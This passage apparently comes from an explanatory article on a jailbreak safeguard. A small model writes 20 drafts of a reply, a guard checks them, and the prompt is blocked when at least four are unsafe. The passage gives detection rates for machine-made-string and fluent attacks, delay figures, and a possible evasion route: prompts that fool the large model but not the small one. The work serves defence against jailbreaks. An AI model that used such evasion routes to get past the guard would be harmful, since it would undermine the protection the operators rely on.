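3. The software blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts, which means at least four, are unsafe.

The jailbreak doesn't have to work reliably on the small model. If each draft had a 30% chance of being unsafe, and the drafts were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least four of the 20 were unsafe. At a 10% chance per draft, that falls to 13%, so the jailbreak still has to transfer fairly often for the alarm to work.

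On average, the safeguard missed 32.4% fewer attacks than the same guard reading only the prompt, and both classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The reduction was 57% for attacks that add machine-made strings but only about 8% for fluent attacks. A very small model may answer almost any harmful request, so some of the gain may come from its drafts making the subject of a disguised prompt easier for the guard to recognise, rather than from shared weaknesses.

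An attacker could look for a prompt that misleads the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the models split text into different tokens.

The method saves time mainly when the protected model is large. Checking took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on a data-centre processor, while waiting for one large model to finish its answer and then checking it could take more than five minutes. An assistant with a 3-billion-parameter model would gain much less, and the guard in these tests was larger than that, at 8 billion parameters. The method suits a phone that passes difficult requests to a larger model on a server. The company would have to run the small model on the server too, because the phone's owner could alter or remove a copy on the phone.
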